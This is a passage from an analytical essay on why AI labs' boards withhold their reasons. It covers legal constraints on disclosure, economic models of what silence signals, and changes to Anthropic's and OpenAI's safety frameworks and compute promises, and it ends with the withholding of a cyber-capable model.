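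The judge did let Baylor withhold the lawyers' interview notes and memoranda, which are protected separately as "work product." But in June 2020 the court ordered Baylor to produce work product as well, according to Presnell on Privileges' *Major Decision—Court Orders Baylor to Produce Lawyers’ Internal Investigation Work Product* (2020). A Tennessee school board also lost its privilege after releasing a lawyer's report, though it had further weakened its claim by naming the lawyer as an expert witness.

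A company is much less likely to waive privilege if it announces only what its lawyers concluded than if it also publishes the evidence that would let readers judge the conclusion. Judge Pitman contrasted Baylor's case with one in which an email did not waive privilege because it said only that a lawyer had confirmed the company was not infringing a rival's rights. OpenAI's short summary of the WilmerHale review is consistent with avoiding the risk of waiver, although no public evidence shows that privilege was the reason for its brevity.

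Showing the report privately to one outsider may forfeit the privilege. McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* quotes a 2015 federal appeals decision, *Schaeffler v. United States*, for the general rule that sharing privileged communications with an outsider waives the privilege. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. Shareholders can also sometimes obtain privileged material. Crowell & Moring's *The Evolving Landscape of Legal Privilege in Internal Investigations* describes how the Delaware Supreme Court made Wal-Mart give privileged investigation material to a shareholder.

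Still, privilege is a weaker excuse for silence than companies sometimes suggest. Waiving it exposes documents to an opponent in court, who may have to keep them confidential, as the women suing Baylor did. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the directors' own knowledge, so directors who lost trust in a chief executive before they called a lawyer can explain why without mentioning legal advice.

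### The risk of accusing someone

A board that publicly accuses its chief executive of lying may be sued for defamation, and so may any director who repeats the accusation. Under American law, truth is a complete defence, and the executive would have to show that the board damaged his reputation by making a false statement of fact to others.

A famous executive would also have to meet the standard of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which the Supreme Court later extended to public figures. He must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Carelessness is not enough, because *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) requires evidence that the speaker seriously doubted the statement. OpenAI's directors could therefore have had a good defence if they honestly believed Sutskever's memo, even though nobody had checked parts of it. But establishing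 that defence may still take years and a lot of money.

The board's phrase "not consistently candid" would be hard to prove false. A jury could much more easily assess a statement that Altman had told Murati the lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review. Calling that statement an opinion would not necessarily protect the board, because under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) an opinion that implies false facts can be defamatory. The details that would let outsiders check an accusation would therefore also give the executive a specific statement to sue over.

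California law protects witnesses from defamation suits over what they say in court, so Murati took less legal risk by describing the episode under oath than the board would have taken by describing it in a press release.

The company cannot waive this constraint, because the right to sue belongs to the executive. He can give up that right, for instance in a departure agreement, but such agreements often bar each side from criticising the other, so the public learns even less.

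### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Directors, employees and contractors may not reveal such information without permission, though they may disclose it in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. The company may publish its own secrets but then loses the protection, a principle the Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data.

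Some details are dangerous as well as valuable. If a lab's model finds a flaw in widely used software, the lab has good reason to withhold working instructions for exploiting it until someone fixes the flaw. No general American statute forbids discussing software flaws, so the lab usually stays quiet by its own judgement or under an agreement with the software's maker. Export controls and classification can legally require silence in particular cases, and a government that takes part in a release decision may add secrecy of its own.

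A board can usually give its reason without revealing the secret. It could announce that it voted five to two for delay because testers had seen the model break into corporate networks. That announcement would not help a hacker or a competitor. Outsiders would still need confidential test results to check the claim about the model, so protecting these secrets is a better excuse for withholding the evidence than the explanation.

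### What a company may say when it sells shares

Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering securities before it files a registration statement. Lawyers call a violation "gun jumping", as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" to include publicity that builds interest in the shares, so companies preparing to sell shares tend to say little in public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement. It used Rule 135, which permits a limited notice, and said little more than that it might go public and had not set a price or a number of shares.

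The SEC does let companies keep releasing the kind of ordinary factual information they already gave customers. A lab's announcement that it is delaying a model because of a test result could often qualify, although a lawyer might worry about a long article praising the company's restraint. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues) reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting many more companies communicate more freely around offerings.

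Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic must also follow Regulation FD, the SEC's rule on selective disclosure. Alphabet has been subject to it for years, but OpenAI is not a listed company. Under eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a company that tells certain people, mainly market professionals and shareholders who might trade on the news, something important and not yet public must also tell everyone. According to Deloitte's *Part 243 — Regulation FD* (2000), it must do so simultaneously if the selective disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

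Regulation FD prevents Anthropic from privately telling a fund manager why it withheld a model, but not from explaining the decision publicly. It also exempts disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so it would allow an outside examiner to see the company's reasons on those terms.

The rules against securities fraud may do more to encourage silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate part (b) of the SEC's Rule 10b-5 simply by staying silent. It can violate the rule with a half-truth, a statement that misleads investors because of what it leaves out. For example, a lab might announce that it shelved a model for safety reasons but omit that it also lacked the chips to run it. If the shortage matters to investors, the announcement carries a legal risk that silence would not.

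Securities law occasionally requires companies to give reasons. A listed company must report its chief executive's departure within four business days, but need not say why. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, however, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sent it on the subject. A dissenting director at Anthropic can therefore lawfully make an objection public by resigning.

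### Why courts seldom ask for reasons

Lawsuits force boards to keep a record of their reasons only to a limited extent, because of the business judgment rule. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A court will uphold a decision that has any rational business purpose unless a challenger overcomes the presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision.

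That purpose need not have been the directors' actual reason. A judge who can see a sensible case for delaying a model does not have to find out whether the directors had it in mind. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reproduces a 2013 opinion, *In re Trados*, which separates the standard of conduct for directors from the standard of review that a court applies. Directors ought to act loyally and carefully, but a court applying a lenient test may never examine whether they did.

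This restraint is defensible because judges know less about business than directors do, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every mistake would avoid worthwhile risks. Laster and Zeberkiwicz (2014) also quote a court's remark that "a corporation is not a New England town meeting", since Delaware law gives the power to manage a company to its board rather than its shareholders.

The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation adds little pressure on directors. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in balancing profit against the public benefit if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve their decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and at a listed company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public therefore cannot sue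 Anthropic to enforce it, even though the company's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity.

Litigation encourages boards to record that they discussed safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety, which supported the claim that the directors had made no effort to oversee it. An AI lab's lawyers can therefore advise its board to put safety on every agenda. The minutes would then show that the board discussed safety, but not whether the discussion changed anyone's vote.

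Directors have some duty to inform shareholders. When they ask shareholders to vote, they must disclose all the material facts, though they need not engage in "self-flagellation" (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Even without a vote, they may not knowingly lie to shareholders. Beyond that, the duty is, in Dibadj's words, "painfully unclear".

### Who may read the minutes

Section 220 of the Delaware Code sometimes lets stockholders see a board's records without first suing over its decision. Fox Rothschild notes that any stockholder can use it, however few shares they own. The stockholder must demand the records in writing and under oath, describe them, and have a purpose reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder.

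Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*). Press reports can meet this burden. In March 2026, in a case about the media company Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court agreed unanimously that judges may rely on articles from reputable outlets (Rosenello and Brown, *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence*). The court also ruled, three to two, that in exceptional circumstances a stockholder may use articles published after the demand.

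In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the range of company records that stockholders can see. They can now get board and committee minutes, materials the board received in connection with its actions, and a few other formal documents. To obtain other specific records, such as emails, they must normally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. If the minutes do not exist, a court can order the company to produce an equivalent. Applying the new text, a Delaware court still awarded one stockholder nearly all the records he sought.

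Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend keeping detailed minutes that match the company's public statements, because gaps and contradictions help shareholders argue for access to more records. This advice is sensible and may produce better records, but it also makes the people writing the minutes aware that a hostile reader may later compare the minutes with those statements.

The public has no right to inspect a company's internal records. A campaigner could buy a share in Anthropic and demand them as a shareholder, but wanting to know whether a decision was really about safety would not by itself be a proper purpose. Even if the demand succeeded, the company could redact passages unrelated to her purpose and impose reasonable limits on her use of the documents, which might prevent her from publishing what she learned. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares she could buy. At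 any lab, a decision that managers make without the board may leave no minutes to inspect.

### What silence is worth as evidence

If a board could freely disclose and prove a good reason, we would expect it to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981, using models in which a seller knows a product's quality and can disclose it, with proof, at no cost. Sellers of the best products disclose, so buyers lower their opinion of everyone who stays silent. The next-best sellers then do better by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain by speaking.

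Suppose 100 boards have each dismissed an executive, 50 for a good reason and 50 for a bad one. If all of them can explain themselves freely and prove what they say, the 50 with good reasons speak. Only the other 50 stay silent, so the public can infer that a silent board had a bad reason.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this reasoning can fail. In his model, some managers have no information to disclose, and investors cannot distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news. A legal bar has the same effect. Suppose 50 boards have good reasons and 50 have bad ones, and the law bars 40% of each group from speaking. Of the boards with good reasons, 30 speak and 20 cannot. All 50 boards with bad reasons stay silent, 20 because the law bars them and 30 by choice. Since 20 of the 70 silent boards have good reasons, silence should lower a listener's confidence that a board's reasons are good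 from 50% to about 29%, rather than to zero.

| Share of boards barred from speaking | Silent boards | Silent boards with a good reason | Chance that a silent board has a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| 40% | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| 80% | 90 | 40 | 44% |

Boards with bad reasons would keep quiet even if the law let them speak, so how strongly silence counts against a board depends on how often the law stops boards with good reasons from explaining themselves. If safety reasons are more likely than commercial ones to involve dangerous details or accusations against a colleague, silence is weaker evidence against a safety motive than the average rate at which the law silences boards would suggest.

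The example also assumes that boards can prove their reasons, but motives are very hard to prove. If nobody could check, the 30 unbarred boards with bad reasons would claim good ones. Both the 40 silent boards and the 60 that spoke would then be evenly split between good and bad reasons, so a listener would learn nothing from silence or from a stated reason. Real cases probably fall in between, since documents can expose some lies and the law punishes some of those.

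### When the company could have spoken

A listener should therefore ask who could have lifted the bar on giving reasons. If half of the 20 barred boards with good reasons could lift the bar and did, only 10 of the 60 boards still silent (17%) would have a good reason.

| Constraint | Who can lift it | What the company's silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Director's confidentiality | The board | Little about a lone director, more about the board |
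| Attorney-client privilege | The company, at some legal risk | Something, if it could explain without citing its lawyers |
| Defamation | The person accused | Little about missing details, more if there is no explanation at all |
| The company's own trade secrets | The company, which then loses them | Little about missing technical details |
| Another company's secrets | That other company | Little, if the explanation depends on them |
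| Limits before a share offering | Nobody, until the company files | Little for a short time |
| Regulation FD | Nobody, but it permits public statements | Much, if the company offers it as the only excuse |

The law therefore requires silence in a fairly narrow set of cases: other people's secrets, promotion of shares before a filing, and anything a government has lawfully ordered a company to withhold. In most other cases, a company is weighing the harm it might suffer by speaking. This can be honest, since directors who carelessly gave up a valuable legal privilege would be failing the company. But silence is then the company's choice, and outsiders can ask whether a shorter or more careful explanation would have avoided the harm.

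Companies also create restrictions that no statute requires, including contracts that stop departing employees from criticising the company. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic kept the bankers handling its share offering from doing OpenAI work for six months. A company may have good commercial reasons for such terms, but it cannot fairly say the law required them.

For a few days in November 2023, the four directors who had removed Altman were OpenAI's entire board and could have authorised a fuller explanation, at some risk of a lawsuit. Once three of them, including Toner, left, that power passed to the new board. Toner's silence until May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that her reasons were bad. OpenAI's continuing silence about how WilmerHale reached its conclusions is more suspicious, although the fear of losing legal privilege could explain some of it.

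## Why do labs word their safety rules so loosely, and what can be inferred when they change them?

Labs publish safety frameworks that describe in advance what they will do about dangerous models. Outsiders often can't use these frameworks to check whether a lab kept its word, because the wording would fit almost any decision the lab might make.

### What vague wording does for an organisation

*Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, a 1984 paper by the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg, challenged the idea that managers should always be as clear as possible. Eisenberg called the deliberate use of vague wording strategic ambiguity. People who disagree can sign up to the same vague statement because each can read their own view into it. Leaders can later change course by reinterpreting the statement instead of abandoning it. Vagueness also favours speakers with good reputations,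 because listeners who trust them interpret their words charitably.

A safety framework has to satisfy researchers who joined the lab because AI frightens them, investors who want a return, and officials deciding whether to regulate. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". A worried researcher can read "acceptable" as almost zero, while an investor can read it as whatever other labs accept. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording across the industry. All twelve labs they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

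Anthropic's staff read one of its rules in two ways. The rule required "ASL-3" security, a standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people thought the standard also required protection against skilled employees with authorised access, while others had a lower bar in mind. In May 2025, the month it put the standard into force, Anthropic amended a footnote to say that the standard did not cover such employees. It explained that the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model.

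Karnofsky calls this confusion, and he may well be right. Careless drafting can have all the effects that Eisenberg described without anyone planning them, so an outsider can't infer from a vague clause alone that the lab was deliberately vague.

### Which clauses could an outsider find broken?

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve labs, at 34%, so using its wording as a sample is fairly generous to the labs. The phrases below come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

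| What Anthropic undertakes | What an outsider would need to know to find it broken |
|---|---|
| If clearly ahead, to delay risky work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | What Anthropic believes about rivals' unreleased models, and how large a lead is "significant" |
| To match careful rivals' safeguards "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts" | How hard Anthropic tried to find out |
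| In other cases, to "strongly consider pausing" | Whether its leaders considered it |
| To minimise redactions, for reasons that "include but are not limited to" four listed ones | Which other reasons Anthropic would accept |
| To give the full risk report to "at least 200" employees | How many received it |
| To publish a risk report "every 3-6 months" | The date |

The first two undertakings also leave the decision to an unspecified "we". Anthropic is clearer about who approves its risk reports. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally give final approval, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other labs are dangerous anyway. Most of the labs that Stelling and colleagues studied used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as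 important as pausing development.

Only the last undertaking in the table is easy to check from outside. Precise wording does not make a promise checkable, since the figure of 200 is exact but only insiders can count the recipients. A lab can also keep a checkable promise without becoming any safer. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces the risk reports to be good.

Precise rules do expose lapses, however. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on the policy's update page that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial and the explanation plausible, but readers could see that Anthropic had broken a rule and then loosened it,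 and could judge whether the lapse justified the change. They could not identify a breach this way if the rule only required a lab to "strongly consider" something.

### The case for leaving room

Labs write their safety rules before they know what the dangerous models will be like. Anthropic, for example, has struggled to define when AI is speeding up AI research dangerously. In 2025 it set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. In February 2026 it replaced both with a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

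If models ordinarily improve ninefold a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. In July Anthropic added that models would not meet this test if they greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Models would also cross the threshold if they could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

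The July clarification lets AI do much of a lab's research without crossing the threshold, which could look like evasion. But Anthropic made its attempts at clarification in public and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company intent on evasion could more easily have used a vaguer phrase.

Test results can be as unclear as definitions. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

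Karnofsky adds that a strict rule can bias the assessment it depends on. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

These are good reasons for loose wording about dangers and remedies, but not about who decides, who may object and when the public finds out, because a lab knows its own organisation in advance. Stelling and colleagues found the most room for improvement in governance, where a lab that copied its peers' best rules would score 75%, while the median lab scored 20%.

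### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

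| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop or delay | When its models outgrow its safety measures | When a model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | When it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| What reckless rivals change | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's project | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to stop |

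The promise had therefore weakened before 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the broader exception for rivals to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. Anthropic put it in a footnote, and many readers continued to believe that the company had bound itself. Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Whether or not anyone intended it, this had the effect Eisenberg described, because people worried about AI relied on the main text while Anthropic could still invoke the footnote.

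Anthropic's main argument for the change was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether the argument works depends on how rivals respond. Suppose that over the next year a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and two careless labs add 2 points each, for a total of 5. If the careful lab pauses, its 1 point disappears, but some of its customers, investors and researchers move to the other two labs, which speed up. If each rival's contribution rises to 2.4 points, the total falls to 4.8 and the pause has helped slightly, but at 2.6 points each the total is 5.2 and the pause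 has done harm. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

The calculation also leaves out whether a pause would persuade others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate the company would instead look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a lab in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone stop, just as a winning chess player can credibly offer a draw. He does not rule out pausing alone in future, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances in advance.

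### Was it competition?

Many critics saw the change as giving in to commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that The Wall Street Journal attributed it to competition, an explanation he thinks oversimplifies the story but "doesn't seem wrong". In a follow-up, he writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

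Anthropic acknowledges that competition mattered. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition", along with weak regulation, in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". People dispute how competition mattered. Close rivals make a lone pause both less useful to the world and more harmful to Anthropic, so evidence that rivals were close supports a safety motive and a commercial one equally.

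The two explanations predict different policies if Anthropic is far ahead, because a pause would still cost it money but no rival could quickly take its place. Version 3.0 requires a delay in just that situation, a requirement that a company retreating purely for profit would have had no reason to include. But the clause applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, so in a close race it hardly constrains the company. Karnofsky himself thinks the upsides and downsides of the clauses about competitors are both "pretty low".

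Timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic published version 3.0 twelve days after announcing a $30 billion funding round, but a lab that raises money or releases a model every month will never be much more than two weeks from one or the other. That round also can't have started the change, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. The company's expectations are better evidence. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standards by then without something like a pause. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise when keeping it was becoming likely to slow the company down. An honest reformer might also act then, because that is when a badly designed rule starts to do damage.

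A measurable replacement would have been better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. In April 2026 it said it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and outsiders cannot see the internal report. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made firmer promises regardless of what its rivals did, such as committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap's goals. They still came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first, because they thought an honest weak promise was better than a strong one that Anthropic would not keep.

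Anthropic has since tightened some rules and loosened others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July it stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. A company interested only in escaping its commitments would probably not have given the trust this new power, although the power places little burden on the company until the trustees use it.

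Published objections from staff would help outsiders more than any of this. Karnofsky mentions considerable discussion inside the company about whether the roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause had. He gives his own side at length and admits several things that embarrass his employer. But he is married to Anthropic's president, and readers see his answers to his colleagues' doubts but not the doubts in the colleagues' own words. Anthropic's announcement also omits the trustees' advice, though the policy required the board to consult them.

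Anthropic also lost some trust over the revision. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its pause promise look more binding than it was, and they accept that people may now be less confident that it will keep its new commitments. This loss of trust is weak evidence about motive, because a company that had honestly changed its mind about an oversold promise would have drawn the same complaints.

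### OpenAI's clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to catastrophic risks. The new version allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risks, and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

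Outsiders can most easily test the promise to make an announcement. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard because of a rival and kept quiet, a leaked document could show that it had broken its word. The condition about overall harm is much harder to test, because OpenAI makes the judgement itself and any single release adds only a little to an existing danger. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's sets a floor, but the least careful lab determines its height. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI may lower its own to 4. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry.

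Adopting the clause did not itself lower any safeguards, so the timing alone does not show a commercial motive, even though OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day, about two weeks after announcing a $40 billion funding round. The clause gave OpenAI the option to lower safeguards later, which a cautious lab might want for an emergency and a less cautious one for convenience. The public could tell which reason applied only when OpenAI used the option, by checking whether it named the rival's system and published its evidence. In September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it called for stronger safeguards, whereas the clause allows weaker ones.

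OpenAI made a more troubling change the same day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it had relaxed its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this off its published list of changes. OpenAI may have had a sound technical reason for the change, but in that case listing it would have done the company little harm.

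### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The promise includes a number, so it sounds like the opposite of strategic ambiguity.

But the number has several possible meanings. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its supply every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

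| Meaning of the promise | Units for alignment | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all computing power, every year | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's supply, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the first year's supply, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The words "to date" rule out the first meaning, though most casual readers probably remembered that one. The other two differ by a factor of four, and OpenAI published no accounts showing which it was using.

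In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20%. That August, after US senators asked about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

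This differed from the original promise, though Altman presented it as the same one. He had dropped the words "to date", which on paper made the commitment larger. He had also widened its purpose from controlling superhuman AI to safety work in general. That could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI needed to do for its customers anyway. OpenAI could therefore keep the second promise while giving almost nothing to the research described in the first.

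This change looks more like a commercial retreat than any other described here. A named leader of the work objected in public, and his account fits Fortune's, although some of Fortune's sources may have been his former colleagues. OpenAI responded by redescribing the promise instead of publishing figures. It may still have honestly changed its mind and decided that several teams would do the work better than one. But it could have said so when it dissolved the team, and it could have published how many chip-hours each team had received. That would have revealed little to competitors and nothing to anyone trying to misuse a model.

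## When a lab holds back a model, can outsiders tell caution from commercial interest?

Refusing to sell a finished model can cost a lab money from the first day, so it looks like better evidence that the lab takes a danger seriously than a change to its safety rules, which it can make without losing customers. Claude Mythos is a good test of this idea because Anthropic withheld one Mythos model in April 2026 and sold another, with safeguards, nine weeks later. Outsiders can ask which reason for waiting fits both decisions.

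### What Anthropic held back

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The partners received up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

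Anthropic said it eventually wanted to sell models this capable to everyone, but first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, who manages the company's research products, attributed the timing mainly to greater confidence in the safeguards.

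### How dangerous was it?

Outsiders can partly check the danger that Anthropic described. The flaws it made public in April included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, and the system's maintainers have since repaired it. For many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a hidden text. When the company reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the text in April.

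Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a panel that Mythos had found almost 300 flaws in Firefox, where the previous model had found about 30. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* quotes him as saying of the risks, "This is why we took the actions we did." The developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, took a similar view in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). According to Banking Dive, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, called the risk very high but asked Anthropic to publish more so that others could study it, even though his bank was one of the project's launch partners.

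All this makes it likely that Mythos was dangerous, but it does not show that Anthropic would have sold the model in April if it had been harmless.

### Was Anthropic short of chips?

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even the industry's record spending on data centres was not buying enough capacity to meet demand.

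Some of the best evidence comes from a draft announcement of Mythos that Anthropic accidentally leaked in March. In the draft, as quoted in Victoria's post *Anthropic's server problem*, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release. That same week, Anthropic cut back its service at peak hours to match demand to its server capacity. The post is a secondhand source, but the prices fit the quotation. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 costs only twice as much.

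The Financial Times also reported the capacity explanation, citing insiders whose motives and knowledge readers could not easily judge. OpenAI suggested the same explanation in a memo to investors the day after the Mythos announcement. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* (Bloomberg) that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at an estimated 1.4. Both companies were moving towards selling shares to the public (Quartz, 2026), so OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look short of capacity.

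OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, for the claim about Mythos. The memo and Thompson's analysis are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. By June, in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson was willing to accept that the model's hacking skills had justified a cautious release.

Amodei's denial that capacity was the constraint is more a denial of bad planning than of a shortage. Speaking to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he did not think the company had bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard". It had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but revenue more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace that would multiply it about eightyfold in a year. He said that a company with enough demand could get more computing power, though it "might just take a month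 or two". The public waited about that long for Fable 5.

Anthropic did gain computing capacity during the wait. Parekh reports in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* that Anthropic agreed in May to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Ojha, in *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, puts the added capacity at more than 300 megawatts within the month, which would be about a fifth of what OpenAI estimates Anthropic had in 2025.

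Anthropic did, however, propose to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos when about 50 organisations had it, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal. The White House refused, partly because officials feared that more users would slow the government's own use of the model. Anthropic evidently believed it could serve more than twice as many organisations, but 120 organisations would still have used far less capacity than the general public.

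### Was it afraid of copies?

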